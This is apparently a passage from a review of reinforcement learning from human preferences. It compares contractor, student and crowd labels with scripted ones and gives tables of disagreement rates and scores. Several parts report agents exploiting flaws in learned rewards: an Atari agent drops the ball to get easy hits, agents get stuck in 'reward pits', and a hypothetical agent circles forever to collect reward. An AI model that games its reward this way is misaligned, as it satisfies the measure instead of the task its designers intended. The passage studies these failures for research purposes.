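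In those two games the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent learned that dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile, because the restart gave it an easy hit. The instructions may have contributed to the contractors' preference. Christiano and colleagues' guide to Breakout lists hitting the ball with the paddle first and breaking the blocks second, and Ibarz and colleagues say they gave their contractors similar instructions, at least in asking them to judge only what the clips showed. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, a penalty that the game's score doesn't include, and the agent became passive.

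In games that require long exploration, people can see which way the agent should go, and the contractors preferred clips in which it seemed to be exploring in particular directions. But the rewards learned from these preferences trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour, which Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits".

The cause may be the loop described earlier, in which an agent repeatedly collects reward by approaching something and backing away. People who judge one short clip at a time may reward the approach more than they penalise the retreat.

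The human labels also arrived less often. The oracle labelled new clips every 100,000 training steps, while the contractors labelled them about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. With human labels, an agent that found a flaw in the reward could therefore exploit it for much longer. Running the oracle on the contractors' schedule would show how much of the difference came from the delay.

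Some of the detail people missed did not matter. In Q\*bert, the reward learned from human labels did not capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two within 25 steps, but it still followed the game's score well over 1,000 steps.

### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME and PEBBLE by having five students who knew nothing about robotics teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. The students were told only the goal and got no advice on how to judge a clip.

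For each student, the researchers started one RIME run and one PEBBLE run at the same time. At each labelling session they mixed the pairs from both runs, so the student didn't know which algorithm had produced a clip. Each run used 100 labels in sessions of ten. Nearly 40% of the students' answers differed from those of a script that used a hand-written backflip reward.

RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught the same robot to do backflips with 900 labels, which they provided themselves.

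Based on simulated noise, we would have expected failure. By the rule, 100 labels with a 40% error rate are worth four clean ones. RIME scored only 247 on Cheetah and 498 on Walker with ten times as many labels, 40% of them flipped at random. But the tasks differ, and backflips may be easy to learn. A run on Hopper with 40% of the script's labels flipped at random would test this directly.

Another explanation is that the students disagreed with the script mostly on pairs that hardly mattered. Early in training, neither clip in a pair is likely to show anything like a backflip, but an oracle picks a winner whenever the rewards differ at all. If a student guessed on 80 of 100 pairs and answered the other 20 correctly, about 40% of the labels would differ from the script's, but the learner would still have 20 correct answers about clear differences.

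The students may also have answered quickly. Each spent about five minutes labelling. If each of a student's two runs used a separate set of 100 labels, the student answered 200 queries at about 1.5 seconds each, whereas the contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per query.

The students may also not have been wrong. The script applies one expert's formula for a good backflip, but a student might prefer a higher jump or a cleaner landing. Labels that follow such a preference consistently can still teach an agent a good backflip, although the agent would score lower by the formula.

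Asking the students some of the questions twice would help distinguish these explanations. If 40% of answers were flipped at random, a student would give the same answer both times on 52% of the repeated questions. A student who guesses on 80% of questions and knows the rest would repeat their answer on 60%, and a student with consistent but different preferences would do so on nearly all of them. Cheng and colleagues write that the gap between human errors and B-Pref's simulated ones needs further study.

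### What people look for in a clip

A steady difference from the script can also come from the way people judge a clip. The oracle adds up the rewards in it, while people may judge it by its regret, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposed. If $V(s)$ is the highest return the agent could still get from state $s$, and the environment involves no chance, the regret of a clip is

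$$\text{regret} = V(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

The term in brackets is the reward collected in the clip plus the most reward the agent can still collect afterwards. Regret is zero if every decision was the best one available.

Suppose an agent is looking for a treasure worth 100, and every step costs 1. The table compares three clips of ten steps.

| Clip | Summed reward | Regret |
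|---|---|---|
| A: starts 30 steps away and walks towards the treasure | −10 | 0 |
| B: starts 30 steps away and walks in the wrong direction | −10 | 20 |
| C: starts 4 steps away, circles for 6 steps, then takes the treasure | 90 | 6 |

The oracle ranks A and B equally and C far above them. A person who judges by regret prefers A to both B and C. The distinction between A and B is the same kind made by the contractors who rewarded any progress towards overtaking in Enduro, and by those who preferred an agent that was exploring in a promising direction.

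Researchers can influence which rule people follow. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen", to judge only what they saw, and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. These instructions favour the summed reward, and so C over A. They also told the contractors to assume average play for a clip that begins after the player's death. The summed reward of such a clip is zero or close to it. Its regret is also zero, because the agent had no decisions left to get wrong, so judged by regret it is as good as a perfect clip.

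Some of the other instructions to contractors describe rules that a sum would not follow. On Hopper and Walker, contractors compared movement to the right first and considered height only if the robots were roughly tied. In a sum, enough extra height could outweigh a little speed. On Reacher, where an arm has to stay close to a target, contractors had to prefer a steady medium distance to being near for a while and far for a while. If the reward falls in proportion to distance, the oracle gives two such clips the same rating when their average distance is the same.

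If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they add up rewards, the reward it fits is still highest for the best action in each state, so an agent that maximises it behaves well. The agent also gets credit for a good step immediately, before it reaches the goal, which may be why human labels beat the true reward on Enduro.

The risk arises because comparisons don't determine the constant added to every step's reward. Ideally, a perfect step would earn zero, but the rewards fit labels on clips of equal length just as well if every step earns 2 more. In the treasure example, a perfect step then earns 2 and a step spent circling earns 1. If the episode ends at the treasure, the agent can earn more by circling forever than by arriving.

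None of B-Pref's six teachers takes account of what the agent could have done instead. Simulating a teacher that does takes more computation than summing rewards, because the program first has to compute the best return available from each state.

### Crowd labels on recorded behaviour

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison, in *Uni-RLHF*. They hired about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning and gave them instructions with five worked examples. They also included some pairs that experts had already labelled, and discarded labels that fell below a set accuracy on those pairs. In a test on a driving task, both the examples and the filter improved the labels, and the final labels agreed with the experts' in 98% of cases.

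All the agents in the main comparison learned offline, from fixed recordings. The researchers fitted a reward to crowd labels or to labels from a script that used the true reward, then trained a policy on the learned reward, with three runs per setting. They tested three offline algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) and two reward models (a plain network like PEBBLE's, and a transformer that follows Preference Transformer and reads a whole segment). The table gives average normalised scores, with scripted labels first and crowd labels second.

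| Algorithm and reward model | Walking and running | Mazes | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, plain | 73.7 / 73.3 | 58.9 / 55.9 | 53.5 / 49.3 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 / 69.1 | 57.7 / 56.1 | 55.4 / 54.1 |
| CQL, plain | 50.9 / 50.1 | 29.3 / 37.1 | 42.4 / 40.2 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 / 55.7 | 45.6 / 50.1 | 41.6 / 42.2 |
| TD3BC, plain | 74.8 / 51.9 | 28.4 / 23.8 | 2.6 / 1.8 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 / 71.8 | 21.6 / 25.4 | 5.4 / 5.6 |

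Crowd labels came out ahead in 7 of the 18 comparisons, including six of the nine with the transformer but only one of the nine with the plain network. This fits the idea that people judge a clip as a whole, which a plain network can't represent well because it scores each step separately. Yuan and colleagues similarly suggest that the transformer captures key events in a way closer to human judgement. With IQL, however, crowd labels lost every comparison with either reward model.

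Single results vary too much to support strong conclusions. On one set of Hopper recordings, IQL with the transformer scored 68 using crowd labels and 37 using scripted labels, but on another set it scored 23 and 64. The scores are also a weak measure of how accurate the learned reward was, since CQL averaged 2.1 on the robot-hand tasks with the true reward and about 40 with either kind of label.

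On five Atari games, with 2,000 comparisons each, crowd labels gave the higher average every time.

| Game | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78 ± 8 | 62 ± 8 | 65 ± 11 |
| Breakout | 80 ± 42 | 3 ± 1 | 34 ± 11 |
| Enduro | 197 ± 5 | 190 ± 8 | 192 ± 8 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

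Only Breakout shows a difference much larger than the variation between runs, though Q\*bert comes fairly close. On Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the two kinds of labels gave practically equal results.

The Breakout result is the opposite of what Ibarz and colleagues found. One reason may be that their agent could try new behaviour and discover the trick of dropping the ball. CQL is designed to stay close to the behaviour in its recordings, so it would be unlikely to adopt a trick that the recorded player didn't use. A preference for hitting the ball is then harmless, and even useful, because it separates good play from bad in clips where no points are scored. Filtering the crowd labels may also have helped.

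The driving tasks offer a fairer test, because the researchers scored agents by how often they reached their destination, not by the reward that the script used. That reward was a hand-made formula with eight parts, including a penalty for collisions and a bonus for being in the right lane. A person who disagrees with such a formula may be right when it describes the task imperfectly. On a left turn across a junction, agents succeeded 70% of the time with crowd labels, 52% with scripted labels and 53% when trained directly on the formula. In one recorded case, the agent trained on the formula hit the car in front, while the one trained on crowd labels stopped and waited. Crowd labels also did better than scripted ones on ordinary cruising (62% against 55%) and about equally well when other cars cut in (80% against 81%).

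### How often people and scripts disagree

In *MENTOR*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had labellers compare two proposed goals instead of two clips. The upper level of their agent proposes these intermediate goals, and the lower level tries to reach them. On two tasks, steering through four rooms and pushing a block with a robot arm, 10% to 20% of the human labels differed from the script's.

Agents learned at about the same speed from human and scripted labels, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that scripted labels could stand in for human ones. The evidence is weak, partly because they ran the human version once and the scripted version five times. Learning speed also depends little on the labels in their method. In one test, the agent mastered its task after about 1,820 episodes with 180 labels, and after about 1,410 episodes with roughly 2,800. If fifteen times as many labels make so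 little difference, errors in 10% to 20% of them would be hard to detect.

Yuan and colleagues also cite the original Preference Transformer experiments, in which a small set of expert labels often disagreed with scripted ones. They take this as a sign that scripted labels can be misleading.

The table lists the measured rates, including those from Mu and colleagues' tests on Walker. The last column gives the value of a label under the (1 − 2ε)² rule, treating every disagreement as a random error.

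| Study | What people compared | Disagreement | Value of a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | driving clips, after examples and filtering | 2% (with experts) | 0.92 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Atari clips | 5–10% | 0.81–0.64 |
| Zhou and colleagues | intermediate goals | 10–20% | 0.64–0.36 |
| Mu and colleagues | Walker clips chosen as easy to tell apart | 13% | 0.55 |
| Mu and colleagues | Walker clips chosen by model disagreement | 33% | 0.12 |
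| Cheng and colleagues | Hopper clips, without guidance | nearly 40% | 0.04 |

The rates are not strictly comparable. Yuan and colleagues compared their workers with experts, who may share a viewer's habits, while most of the others compared theirs with a formula. Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they identified a mistake. But a twentyfold range is still too wide for any one error rate to represent people in general. The two rows from Mu and colleagues are for the same task, and their rates differ by a factor of 2.5 depending only on how the learner chose its queries.

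B-Pref's 10% error rate lies within this range, but it fits people who know the goal and see fairly clear differences. It is too low for untrained labellers comparing the pairs that PEBBLE and RIME select. Raising ε to 0.4 would match the students' rate of disagreement, but it would imply that their labels carry almost no information, yet RIME learned a backflip from 100 of them. A more realistic simulated teacher would need separate error rates for close and clear pairs, measured on the queries the learner selects. It would also need to label with a reward that differs somewhat from the one used to score the agent.
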